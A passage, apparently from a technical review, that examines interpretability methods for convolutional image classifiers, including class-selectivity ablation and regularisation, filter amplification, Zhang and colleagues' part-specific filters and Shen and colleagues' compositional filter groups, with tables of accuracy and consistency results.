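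The four most important filters for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing just those four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. The results for the top 20 were more striking:

| Filters left in the layer | Ski resorts against all other classes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
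| Only the top 20 for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts held on average across all the classes. Removing a class's top 20 filters lowered its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. So although the network spreads each class over several filters, its accuracy on a class depends mostly on a small fraction of the layer.

Removing these 20 filters must also have reduced accuracy on classes other than ski resorts, because overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points and ski resorts, as one class in 365, could account for at most 0.27 of that. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar pattern, in which some units matter to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

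Bau and colleagues also found that the filters that best matched a labelled concept tended to be important to many classes. Filters important to only one class, or to none, were harder to interpret. This makes sense for scenes, because snow or a bed appears in several kinds of place. It is a difficulty for attempts to make filters clearer by giving each one a single class.

### Training for more or less selectivity

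Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective filters in the first place, because it removes filters that the rest of the network has already learned to use. Leavitt and Morcos instead changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

To get the mean selectivity, they averaged the class selectivity index over the filters in each layer and then across layers, excluding the output layer. Because training minimises the loss, a positive α rewards selective filters and a negative α penalises them. When α is zero, the network trains as usual. For each setting, they trained 20 networks with different random starting points.

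Penalising selectivity at α = −1 raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent, while mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At α = −3, selectivity was down to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Penalties stronger than α = −3.5 increasingly harmed accuracy.

The other networks did not become more accurate, but they could lose most of their selectivity with only a small drop in accuracy. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two points. A network similar to VGG-16 lost half a point when they cut its selectivity by a factor of five.

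Training might reduce the penalty by moving class information into mixtures of filters, where the index wouldn't detect it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer's axes that made its channels as selective as possible. The highest selectivity they could recover fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than move selectivity into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum hardly changed. Individual filters became less selective, but linear combinations of them could still be about as selective as before. This may be because the classifier that follows has to separate the classes using linear combinations.

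Rewarding class selectivity lowered every network's accuracy, even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. At α = 5, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from over 51 to about 25 per cent. In the ResNet-20, strong rewards also left many filters permanently inactive. This does not fully explain the loss, because accuracy remained poor when the researchers used an activation function that keeps filters from dying.

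Early layers might be responsible for much of this damage, since edges and textures are useful for many classes. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with the extra term applied to only the first three or the last three layers. Rewarding selectivity in the last three layers still lowered accuracy immediately in both ResNets, although the classifier that follows has to separate the classes anyway. Penalising selectivity there raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak, while the ResNet-20 got worse. Penalising it in the first three layers worked better, improving the ResNet-18 and having little effect on the ResNet-20. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output.

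### Amplifying shared filters

Amplifying a filter tests whether it can push the network towards a class, but a shared filter may push it towards the wrong one. Suppose a filter in the last convolutional layer responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cats, and its classifier weights are 3 for dog and 1 for cat. Raising its average activation by 10 adds 30 to the dog score but only 10 to the cat score. Someone who amplified this filter because it responds to cats would make the network more likely to answer "dog", and amplifying it further would increase the error.

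In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested rules for choosing filters on a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10. The network had 224 filters in three convolutional layers. They were developing the Manifestation Unit Protocol, a format for storing statistics about a network's components so that people can query them in ordinary language. The protocol lists the three classes most strongly associated with each filter.

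Each trial was an attempt to change the network's prediction from one class to another by multiplying the activations of eight filters associated with the target class by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. Testing 90 pairs of classes at three amplification strengths gave 270 trials for the main rule.

| How the eight filters were chosen | Success rate |
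|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% |
| By selectivity for the target class | 58.9% |
| By selectivity, using only filters whose top class is the target | 76.3% |

The low success rate for random filters shows that large activations alone rarely produce the requested class. Requiring the target to be each filter's top class raised the rate by 17.4 points, because it excluded filters that were more closely tied to another class. Nearly a quarter of the trials still failed, and the failures clustered among similar classes, whose filters overlap. Chouman and colleagues later got 88 of the 90 pairs to work by searching for better settings for the failed pairs. That figure is less informative because they tuned the settings after seeing which pairs failed.

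Amplification depends on some entanglement. Multiplying an activation of zero gives zero, so amplifying a filter that is completely inactive on images of dogs cannot change a prediction from dog to cat. The filters that changed predictions must therefore have been at least slightly active on images of the original class. The multipliers also push activations far beyond their usual range, so a successful trial shows that a filter can change a prediction, but not that it does so at normal activation levels.

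Chouman and colleagues therefore also removed filters. For images that the network had classified correctly, they switched off eight filters whose top class was the correct one. Accuracy fell from 100 to 61.7 per cent, whereas switching off eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points. Deer were the exception, with a gap of only 4.7 points between chosen and random filters. They counted 24 selective filters for deer and between 29 and 57 for each of the other nine classes. These counts total at least 285, but the network has 224 filters, so some filters must have been counted for more than one class.

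Amplifying a filter can also have different effects in different parts of an image. Bau and colleagues took a network that generates pictures of churches and forced 20 filters associated with doors to be highly active at chosen positions. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. Later layers evidently combined the amplified signal with the rest of the scene.

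### Is class selectivity harmful?

The regulariser experiments are the strongest evidence that training filters to favour single classes can reduce accuracy. Unlike ablation, they test the effect of this training directly, and accuracy fell in all three networks. Researchers who propose a method for making filters class-specific need to show that it avoids this loss or that clearer filters justify it.

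The results give less support to the idea that selectivity is harmful when networks develop it on their own. Reducing it improved accuracy in only one of the three networks, by about two points. In the other two, selectivity was largely unnecessary, which does not show that it was harmful. Leavitt and Morcos also caution that their results may reflect quirks of benchmark datasets and that they tested only image classifiers.

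Defenders of class-specific training can also reply that this regulariser is a crude way to achieve it. It rewards each filter separately, so several filters could specialise in the same class while other classes have none. A method that assigns filters to classes, or lets similar classes share them, works differently and might harm performance less. The experiment on the last three layers weakens one version of this reply, since performance still suffered when the reward was confined to the layers nearest the output.

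People may also want selective filters for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who needs to inspect or repair a network might accept a small loss of accuracy in return for clearer filters, though probably not a loss as large as the one at α = 5.

Anyone who trains filters to be class-specific should test the result class by class. Overall accuracy could stay almost unchanged while accuracy on a few classes falls sharply, and removing a filter that looks specific to dogs may reduce accuracy most on another class. Removing filters in groups would help reveal duplicates. It would also show how much a class depends on a few filters, which matters because concentrating a class in fewer filters leaves fewer others to compensate if one fails.

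Morcos and colleagues noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so their results may not apply to a filter that detects wheels or ears. The ski resort and bedroom examples suggest that this difference matters, because the filters for snow and beds were easy to interpret and important to the network's decisions even though several classes shared them. A filter trained to respond to one recognisable part could also be easy to interpret without belonging to a single class.

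## Training each filter to respond to one object part

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) introduced a method for training each filter to respond to one object part, such as a cat's head, at one place in the image. The method needs no part labels, only the class labels used in ordinary training, and the network learns which part each filter responds to. Zhang and colleagues also wanted each filter to respond to a single class, so a filter for dogs' heads should not activate when the image shows a cat.

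The method adds a mask and a loss term to a layer. The mask deletes any activation far from the filter's strongest response. The loss term adjusts the weights so that the mask has less to delete and the filter responds less to other classes. Both use the same set of templates, but later experiments showed that they have different effects.

### Templates and masks

A template is a grid of weights the same size as the feature map. An n by n map has n² positive templates, one for each position where the part could be, and each describes what the map should look like if the part is there. The map also has one negative template for images that don't contain the part, so a 14 by 14 map has 197 templates.

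In a positive template, the weight of the cell in row i and column j is

t(i, j) = τ × max(1 − β·d/n, −1)

where d is the number of steps along rows and columns from that cell to the template's centre, β controls how quickly the weight falls, and τ sets the scale. Every weight in the negative template is −τ. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to 0.5/n². For n = 14, the expression 1 − β·d/n becomes 1 − 2d/7, which gives these weights:

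| Steps from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, in units of τ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 | −1 |

The weight is positive within three steps of the centre, turns negative at four, and stays at its lowest value from seven steps outward. The positive cells form a diamond of 25 cells out of 196, or fewer if the centre is near an edge. The weights further out are negative rather than zero so that a second peak there counts against the match instead of having no effect.

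To mask a feature map, the network finds the filter's strongest cell, takes the positive template centred there, and multiplies the map by the template cell by cell. It then replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a filter responds to a cat's head with an activation of 10 in one cell and 7 in the next, and to the tail with an activation of 8 nine steps away. Leaving aside the common factor τ, the mask keeps the 10, reduces the 7 to 5 and sets the 8 to zero, so the next layer receives only the response to the head.

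The network masks every image in this way, during training and afterwards. It never uses the negative template as a mask, because the class of a new image is unknown. If a filter for dogs' heads responds to a cat, the mask still passes on the filter's strongest response. The mask can therefore restrict where a filter responds, but not which classes it responds to.

### The mutual information loss

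The loss depends on how well each feature map fits each template. The fit is the sum of the products of their cells:

fit(x, T) = sum over i and j of x(i, j)·t(i, j)

A map with a single activation of 10, at the head, scores 10τ against the template centred on the head. If the map also has an activation of 10 at the tail, nine steps away, it scores 10τ − 10τ = 0 against that template and 0 against the template centred on the tail. A filter that responds strongly to both parts therefore matches neither template well.

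Zhang and colleagues convert the fit into a probability:

p(x | T) = exp(fit(x, T)) / Z(T)

Z(T) is the sum of exp(fit) over the feature maps of all the training images. A map with no activation has a fit of 0 with every template, but dividing by Z(T) makes it most probable under the negative template. Active maps all have negative fits with that template, so its Z(T) is the smallest.

The loss for a filter is minus the mutual information between its feature maps, X, and the templates, T:

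loss(filter) = −MI(X; T) = −sum over T of p(T) × sum over x of p(x | T)·log[p(x | T)/p(x)]

Here p(T) is the prior probability of template T, and p(x) is the average of p(x | T) over all templates, weighted by p(T). The mutual information is high if the feature map clearly shows where the part is or that it is absent. This quantity differs from the mutual information score, which relates a filter's average activation to a class and ignores position.

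Zhang and colleagues' settings give every template the same prior probability, which is 1/197 on a 14 by 14 map. The mutual information therefore cannot exceed ln 197, or 5.28 nats. The equal probabilities are convenient but unrealistic. They imply that the part is absent from only one image in 197, whereas with six equally common classes, five images in six belong to other classes.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

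Zhang and colleagues show that the loss can be split into three terms:

loss(filter) = −H(T) + H(present or absent | X) + average over x of [p(present | x) × H(position | x)]

H stands for entropy. The first term depends only on the prior probabilities, so training cannot change it. (The published formula for the entropy of the position lacks its minus sign, but the derivation makes sense only with it.)

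The second term penalises feature maps that leave it unclear whether the part is present. If a map assigns probability 0.5 to a head at one position and 0.5 to no head, the uncertainty about presence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, even though the position is certain if the head is there. Training therefore pushes the filter to respond clearly or not at all.

The third term penalises feature maps with more than one plausible position. If a filter responds equally to a cat's head and tail, something is certainly present, but the two positions are equally likely, so the uncertainty is again 0.693 nats. This term discourages filters from mixing parts of a single class.

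Zhang and colleagues describe the second term as making a filter respond to only one class, but the formula contains no class labels. A filter that responds clearly to one wheel in every image of a car or truck, and never to a dog, would have almost no uncertainty of either kind. The training procedure is what pushes the filter to respond to only cars or only trucks.

### How a filter gets its class

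The training procedure assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most. For each image, it sums the activations in the filter's feature map. It then averages these sums over the images of each class and picks the class with the highest average. If a filter's average sums are 12 for dogs, 9 for cats and 3 for cows, it becomes a dog filter. The assignment requires class labels but no information about parts.

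The class label of each training image then determines which template the filter should match:

- If the image belongs to the filter's class, the target is the positive template centred on the strongest cell.
- If it belongs to any other class, the target is the negative template.

Training changes each cell of the feature map roughly in proportion to its weight in the target template. Once a map fits its target better than average, the loss strengthens a dog filter's response near its peak on images of dogs and weakens it elsewhere. On images of cats, the loss weakens the response everywhere. A small initial preference for dogs can therefore become much stronger.

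This procedure approximates the full loss, which would compare each map with all 197 templates. Zhang and colleagues keep only the target template because they expect it to fit much better than the others after the early stages of training. They also update Z(T) only gradually to save computation. The network learns from the sum of the classification loss and the filter losses, which are weighted according to how strongly the filters respond.

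The loss does not specify which part each filter should respond to. It is also applied to each filter separately, so several filters can learn to respond to the same part of the same animal while no filter responds to other parts.

### Networks, images and measures

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. In each network, they applied the method to the last convolutional layer and to a new convolutional layer they added above it. The lower layers started from weights learned on ImageNet.

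They needed images with labelled parts to test the filters, though not to train them, and used three datasets:

- The ILSVRC 2013 DET Animal-Part dataset has boxes around the heads and legs of 30 kinds of animal.
- CUB200-2011 has about 11,800 photographs of birds from 200 species, with the positions of 15 parts.
- Pascal VOC Part has outlines of the parts of six kinds of animal: birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep.

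In the single-category experiments, each network learned to tell images of one kind of animal from other images. The researchers cropped the pictures around the animal and treated all 200 species in CUB200-2011 as one category, birds. In the multi-category experiments, the networks learned to distinguish either the six VOC Part animals or the 30 ILSVRC animals from one another.

The measure of part interpretability adapts Network Dissection's overlap score. A filter matches a part in an image if the intersection over union of the filter's most active region and the labelled part is above 0.2, a stricter threshold than Network Dissection's 0.04. The filter's score is the share of images in which it matches its best-matching part. Because the researchers merged small parts into larger ones, a filter that responded to the eyes in some photographs and the ears in others could still count as a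 consistent head filter.

Location instability measures how much a filter's strongest response moves relative to fixed points on the animal. For each image, the researchers measured the distance from the strongest response to a labelled landmark, such as the head, and divided it by the image's diagonal. They took the standard deviation of this distance across the 100 images with the strongest responses, then averaged over landmarks and filters. If the distances in three photographs are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, their standard deviation is 0.016, and the filter has probably stayed on one part. Distances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.45 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.18.

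An advantage of the second measure is that it also works for parts without names. A filter for half of a head, or for the place where the tail joins the body, can still have a stable location. But the measure depends on the animal keeping its shape. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, the extended journal version, gives the example of a snake, whose head and tail cannot serve as landmarks because the distance between them keeps changing. The measure also uses only the distance to each landmark, so a filter that moved in a circle around the head would look stable unless its distance to another landmark changed. Finally, it uses only a filter's strongest responses, which are its most reliable.

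### How much clearer the filters became

On VOC Part, part interpretability rose in every network. The figures for six categories come from networks trained with a softmax, and Zhang and colleagues did not test AlexNet on six-category classification.

| Network | One category, ordinary | One category, with part filters | Six categories, ordinary | Six categories, with part filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
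| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | – | – |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.502 | 0.734 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.435 | 0.601 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.723 | 0.897 |

Training each filter to respond to one object part raised the share of images in which the average VGG-16 filter matched its best part from about half to about three-quarters. VGG-S improved much less, and its score for sheep fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

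These scores are biased in favor of the part filters because Zhang and colleagues measured them after applying the mask, which removed all activations outside one compact region. The ordinary filters had no mask. Some of the gain may therefore come from the mask removing stray activations before the measurement.

Location instability is less open to this objection because a mask never moves a filter's strongest response. On the 30 ILSVRC animals, location instability fell from 0.144–0.147 in the ordinary networks to 0.085–0.091. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, that is a drop from about 46 pixels to about 28.

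### Separating the mask from the loss

The 2018 conference paper compared each network with its original version, which had one layer fewer. The journal version added two fairer comparisons. One gave the original network an extra ordinary layer, and the other used masks without the filter loss. These are the average location instabilities for the top layer, with networks trained on one VOC Part category at a time:

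| Network | Original | Extra ordinary layer | Masks only | Masks and filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

The masks account for nearly all of the improvement in the top layer, and in VGG-16 the result was slightly worse with the loss than without it. This is probably because the layer below also has masks, so the top layer receives only one compact region from each of its inputs.

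The extra layer matters more on the bird photographs of CUB200-2011. There, location instability in VGG-16 fell from 0.137 to 0.097 with an ordinary extra layer and to 0.076 with the full method. Adding a layer therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement reported for this network in 2018.

The filter loss had a clearer effect in the lower of the two modified layers. For VGG-16 on the ILSVRC animals, location instability in that layer was 0.142 with ordinary training, 0.136 with masks alone and 0.118 with masks and the loss. On VOC Part, the corresponding figures were 0.139, 0.134 and 0.126. The combined improvement from the masks and the loss was still much smaller than in the top layer.

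The researchers also measured each filter's semantic purity, the share of its total activation before masking that fell within the positive part of its mask. On VOC Part, the loss raised semantic purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. These gains are substantial, since a perfectly even 14 by 14 map would score at most about 0.13. But between 43 and 59 per cent of the activation still fell outside the positive part of the mask, so masking made the filters look much cleaner than the weights alone did.

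The journal version did not repeat these comparisons for part interpretability, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in that measure came from the loss, the masks or the extra layer.

Neither version tested residual networks such as ResNet. Their skip connections add the output of earlier layers to that of later ones, so a single feature map can contain patterns from several filters. Zhang and colleagues left these networks out to keep the evaluation simple. This is a considerable gap because residual networks were already a standard design.

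### Effects on accuracy

Part filters lowered accuracy when a network had to recognise one kind of animal and raised it when the network had to distinguish several. The results for VOC Part, in per cent, show both effects:

| Network | One category, ordinary | One category, with part filters | Six categories, ordinary | Six categories, with part filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.40 | 93.93 | – | – |
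| VGG-M | 96.82 | 94.17 | 81.93 | 88.03 |
| VGG-S | 97.74 | 95.47 | 78.15 | 86.13 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 89.71 | 91.60 |

Across the three datasets, the single-category losses in accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The ordinary networks made so few errors that even a small loss could be a large relative increase in errors. In the worst case, VGG-16 on VOC Part, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.3 to 4.6 per cent.

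The gains with six categories seem to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that rewarding class selectivity lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving filters clear meanings early in training made the rest of the learning easier. But they also added a layer, which might explain some or all of the gains, and the journal version gives no multi-category accuracy for an ordinary network of the same depth.

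The multi-category results on the 30 ILSVRC animals are less informative because each score averages 30 separate yes-or-no predictions per image. Networks with part filters scored 97.99 and 98.72 per cent, against 96.73 and 96.98 for the ordinary ones. If every image shows one of the 30 animals, a network that always predicted "no" would score 96.67 per cent, only slightly below the ordinary networks.

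In the journal version, the researchers also tested filters one at a time, classifying an image as a bird if a filter's highest activation exceeded the best threshold for that filter. The average filter was right 72.1 per cent of the time in the ordinary VGG-16 and 82.4 per cent with part filters. In AlexNet, the figure rose from 68.7 to 75.1 per cent. Individual filters thus became better at identifying the class, although the whole network became slightly less accurate.

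Part filters did not make the networks harder to fool. Attackers can change a prediction by adding small distortions to an image, and the average distortion needed was smaller in all three VGG networks when they had part filters. In VGG-M, it fell from 0.00302 to 0.00243. The journal version attributes this to the networks ignoring textures. The differences were modest compared with the variation within each network, but they don't support the idea that removing mixed filters alone makes attacks harder.

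### Where the assumptions fail

The template assumes that a part occupies one compact region of a fixed size. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) object that the filters can represent only parts in "ball-like areas". With β = 4, the positive region extends about a quarter of the map's width from its centre in each direction. This might suit a cat's head, but it would cut off much of a long tail or an outstretched wing. The fixed size would also suit a head less well in a close-up than in a distant shot, though cropping the photographs around each animal would have reduced this problem. Shen and colleagues, who include one of the method's original developers, instead train groups of filters to cover regions of any shape.

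Each image must also contain only one object, as the journal version acknowledges. In a photograph of two dogs, a filter that correctly detects heads would have two peaks, and the loss would penalize one of them.

A more basic assumption is that classes do not share parts. In the journal version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that dogs' eyes and cats' eyes appear in different surroundings, so separate filters can represent them. This argument is less convincing for cars and trucks, whose wheels can look almost identical. Fong and Vedaldi's filter for the torsos of sheep, cows and horses had a clear meaning, but this loss would push it towards one of those animals. Zhang and colleagues listed filters for shared parts as future work in the 2017 version.

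Giving every filter a single class also leaves fewer filters for each class as the number of classes grows. A layer with 512 filters has about 17 for each of 30 animals, but fewer than three for each of 200 bird species. Zhang, Wu and Zhu warn in the conference paper that accuracy may fall a little when each class has only a few filters. Their experiments used at most 30 classes, so they do not show how much accuracy would fall.

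The loss also discourages a filter from responding at several places in one image, because Zhang and colleagues assume that such a filter has probably found a texture, such as a colour or an edge pattern. They accept that an animal's left and right eyes may need different filters, since the surroundings of one eye mirror those of the other. But parts such as wheels, windows and legs also repeat, and a filter that correctly found both wheels of a car would be penalised if the wheels were far enough apart. Texture can also be the best evidence for a class, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version that the method is unsuited to representing it.

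The filters also tended to concentrate on a few parts. When people named the parts that the filters had learned in the single-category VOC Part networks, 55.8 per cent of the cat filters were for eyes, 32.7 per cent were for the nose and mouth, and none were for the tail. Among the horse filters, 75 per cent were for the torso. In these annotations, torso filters outnumbered head filters for birds, dogs, horses and sheep, although Zhang and colleagues had reported that the networks usually learned animals' heads.

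Crowding also produces duplicate filters, so removing them one at a time would reveal little about what the network depends on. A class may still rely on many filters even when each one has a clear meaning.

### Using part filters to explain predictions

Once someone has named the part that each filter responds to, a prediction can be described in terms of those parts. The journal version estimates how much each part contributed to a prediction. It also examines images that a network wrongly classified as the target animal and marks the regions where its filters wrongly detected particular parts.

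Zhang and Zhu describe a further use of part filters, building a decision tree that summarises how the layers above them reach their decisions. The tree's branches represent patterns in these decisions, from broad at the top to more specific at the bottom. For a given image, the tree shows which filters the network used and how much each one contributed. The tree doesn't classify images itself, and its explanations are unclear when it is unclear what the filters represent.

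These applications and all the measurements of the method above come from the group that developed the filters. The applications show what part filters make possible, but not whether people who rely on such explanations make better judgements about a network.

### Are the filters class-agnostic?

Each filter has a target class, and each image's label determines whether the filter should match a positive or a negative template during training. Guo and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the training "class-agnostic", which is the reason they give for saying that these filters are not class-specific. They tested the later method by Shen and colleagues but not this one, so their experiments do not show whether these filters are class-specific.

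The journal version tests this more directly. For networks trained on the six VOC Part animals, the researchers averaged each filter's highest activation on images of its target class and on images of the other classes. The table shows how many times stronger the average response was to the target class. "Separate" means the network made a yes-or-no prediction for each class, and "softmax" means it produced probabilities that summed to one across the classes.

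| Network and type of output | Masks only | Masks and filter loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-M, separate | 3.0 | 14.4 |
| VGG-M, softmax | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| VGG-S, separate | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| VGG-S, softmax | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| VGG-16, separate | 3.1 | 11.6 |
| VGG-16, softmax | 11.2 | 20.9 |

Some preference for the target class is inevitable, because each filter's target is the class that activates it most. The comparison with masks alone accounts for this, and the loss increased the preference in all six cases, by a large amount in some networks and slightly in others. Every average response to other classes remained above zero, so the filters became more class-specific but not exclusive to one class.

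Guo and colleagues have a stronger case if "class-specific" means that a class's own filters are enough to recognise it, because neither version of the part-filter work tested this by keeping only the filters assigned to one class or by removing them. Guo and colleagues are also right that the filters do not directly show which concepts they represent. Training assigns each filter to a class, but identifying the part it responds to, such as a dog's ear, still requires a person or a labelled dataset.

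## Grouping filters without labels for parts or regions

The part-filter method compares filters with templates, which restricts them to compact areas. Shen and colleagues' compositional CNN removes this restriction by comparing filters with one another instead. It sorts a layer's filters into groups, then trains filters in the same group to respond at the same places in the same images, and filters in different groups to respond at different places. It needs no labels for parts or regions. The idea builds on Fong and Vedaldi's finding that networks usually represent a concept with several filters.

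### Measuring how similar two filters are

To compare filters i and j, Shen and colleagues calculate the Pearson correlation ρ(i, j) between their feature maps over the training images. It is 1 if the two filters' activations rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The similarity is

s(i, j) = ρ(i, j) + 1

so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is never negative.

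The calculation works cell by cell, after subtracting each cell's average over all the images, so two filters score highly only if they respond at the same positions. A filter for heads and a filter for tails don't count as similar just because most bird photographs show both.

### The group loss

For each group, the loss compares the similarity inside the group with the group's similarity to the whole layer:

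loss = −sum over groups of [within(k) / all(k)]

Here within(k) is the sum of s(i, j) over all pairs of filters in group k, and all(k) is the same sum with j running over every filter in the layer. Both sums count each pair in both orders and include each filter's similarity of 2 with itself.

Suppose a layer has four filters. Filters 1 and 2 respond mostly to birds' heads and have a correlation of 0.6. Filters 3 and 4 respond mostly to sky, also with a correlation of 0.6, and the correlation between any head filter and any sky filter is 0. For the group {1, 2}, within(k) is 2 + 2 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 7.2. The four links to the sky filters add 4 × 1 = 4, so the ratio is 7.2/11.2 = 0.643. The sky group has the same ratio, which makes the loss −1.29. Other groupings and correlations give these results:

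| Groups | Correlation between filters for the same thing | Correlation between head and sky filters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.6 | 0 | −1.07 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.6 | 0 | −1.29 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 0 | −1.33 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.50 |

Only the grouping changes between the first row and the second, while the last two rows require the filters to change. Making the two head filters identical gains little. Making the head and sky filters respond in different places gains more, because a cell that shows a head can't also show sky, so groups that respond to different parts of the image can be negatively correlated with each other.

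Training alternates between regrouping the filters and adjusting the network's weights. Shen and colleagues show that, with the weights fixed, choosing the best groups is the same problem as a standard form of spectral clustering. This method links every pair of filters with a strength equal to their similarity, then divides the filters so that the links cut make up as small a share as possible of each group's total link strength. The researchers regroup the filters after every pass through the training images, then hold the groups fixed while they adjust the weights to reduce the classification loss plus the group loss. An accidental early grouping could reinforce itself, because the group loss then makes the grouped filters more similar.

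### Regions of any shape

The similarity measure doesn't depend on shape or size, so a group of filters can come to represent a part of any shape or a region such as the sky. Zhang and colleagues had left filters for textures to future work, and groups that represent regions partly fill this gap. Shen and colleagues intend every filter in a group to cover nearly the whole part or region, and small differences between the filters to capture variations in its appearance.

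The number of groups, K, controls how finely the layer divides the image. Shen and colleagues used 5 groups for most single-category networks and 16 for face attributes. In visualisations of a network trained on faces, 16 groups picked out more detailed patterns than 8. With 5 groups, the 512 filters in VGG-16's last convolutional layer would be split into groups of about 102, and the loss encourages filters in the same group to duplicate one another.

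The group loss also does not link groups to classes. For networks that distinguish several kinds of animal, Shen and colleagues add a second loss that uses the class labels. It describes each image by the average activation of each group and compares two images by multiplying these averages group by group and adding the products. If a cat image gives (3, 0) and a dog image gives (0, 2), the result is 0. If the dog image gives (1, 2), because the first group also responds to dogs, the result is 3. The loss rewards high results for pairs of images from the same class, relative to pairs of images in general. This pushes each group to respond to very few classes, so it also discourages useful shared groups, such as a group for grass that responds to both cow and sheep images.

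### Consistency, coverage and accuracy

Shen and colleagues tested six architectures: VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161. The ResNets matter because Zhang and colleagues had not tested residual networks. The images came from CUB200-2011, Pascal VOC Part and two face datasets, CelebA and Helen.

The main measure, inconsistency, is the entropy of a filter's active pixels over labelled concepts such as head, torso, legs and background. A filter with 90 per cent of its active pixels on heads and 10 per cent on torsos scores 0.325 nats, and one with its active pixels spread evenly over four concepts scores 1.39. A second measure, diversity, is the share of the image's pixels where at least a fifth of the layer's filters are active. The researchers varied the activation threshold to compare networks at equal diversity, and found that compositional filters were more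 consistent than ordinary filters and part filters. Ordinary filters were barely more consistent than feature maps randomly reassigned to other images.

Both measures somewhat favour the compositional CNN. The background counts as a single concept, so a filter that switched from sky to grass would count as perfectly consistent. For the six-animal networks, the only concepts were each whole animal and its background, so consistency on parts was not measured. Diversity favours large groups, because one of five equal groups already contains a fifth of the filters. A layer with 100 small groups, each responding to a different spot, would have a diversity of zero. Diversity measures how much of the image many filters respond to together, so a layer could score well with only a few distinct patterns.

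The effects on accuracy are easier to judge. These are the results for Pascal VOC Part, in per cent:

| Network | One category, ordinary | One category, part filters | One category, compositional | Six categories, ordinary | Six categories, part filters | Six categories, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07 | – | 96.29 | 87.51 | – | 86.37 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 | 89.71 | 91.60 | 87.51 |
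| ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 97.88 | – | 97.30 | – | – | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 | 96.55 | 97.52 | 91.28 | – | 91.75 |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70 | – | 98.14 | 93.48 | – | 92.66 |

Grouping filters lowered classification accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points with one category, and by 0.3 to 1.3 points on the bird photographs of CUB200-2011. On CelebA, two of the three networks improved slightly. Telling faces from other images in Helen was so easy that nearly every network scored 100 per cent.

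The compositional CNN was more accurate than the part-filter network in six of eight comparisons on datasets other than Helen, but the VGG-16 comparison is questionable. The figures it uses for the ordinary and part-filter networks are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, although Shen and colleagues had added batch normalisation to their own VGG-16. The compositional networks also received extra training, because they started from fully trained ordinary networks.

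Shen and colleagues tested the method on at most six classes because they expected that, with more, each class would get too few filters for those filters to have clear meanings. Guo and colleagues later retested it on standard classification datasets.

### Finding sub-classes from broader labels

Two earlier methods looked for hidden classes instead of parts. Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 super-classes of five. The network saw only the super-class labels. Its second-to-last layer had 100 neurons, each a weighted sum of the pooled filter activations, in 20 groups of five. The neurons in a group competed:

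output(i) = exp(a(i)) / (1 + sum over the group of exp(a(k)))

where a(i) is neuron i's activation before the competition. Activations of 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.89, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, so one neuron takes nearly everything. The 1 in the denominator lets all five stay close to zero if none of them fits. The score for a super-class is the highest output in its group, which allows different neurons to specialise in different kinds of fish, for example.

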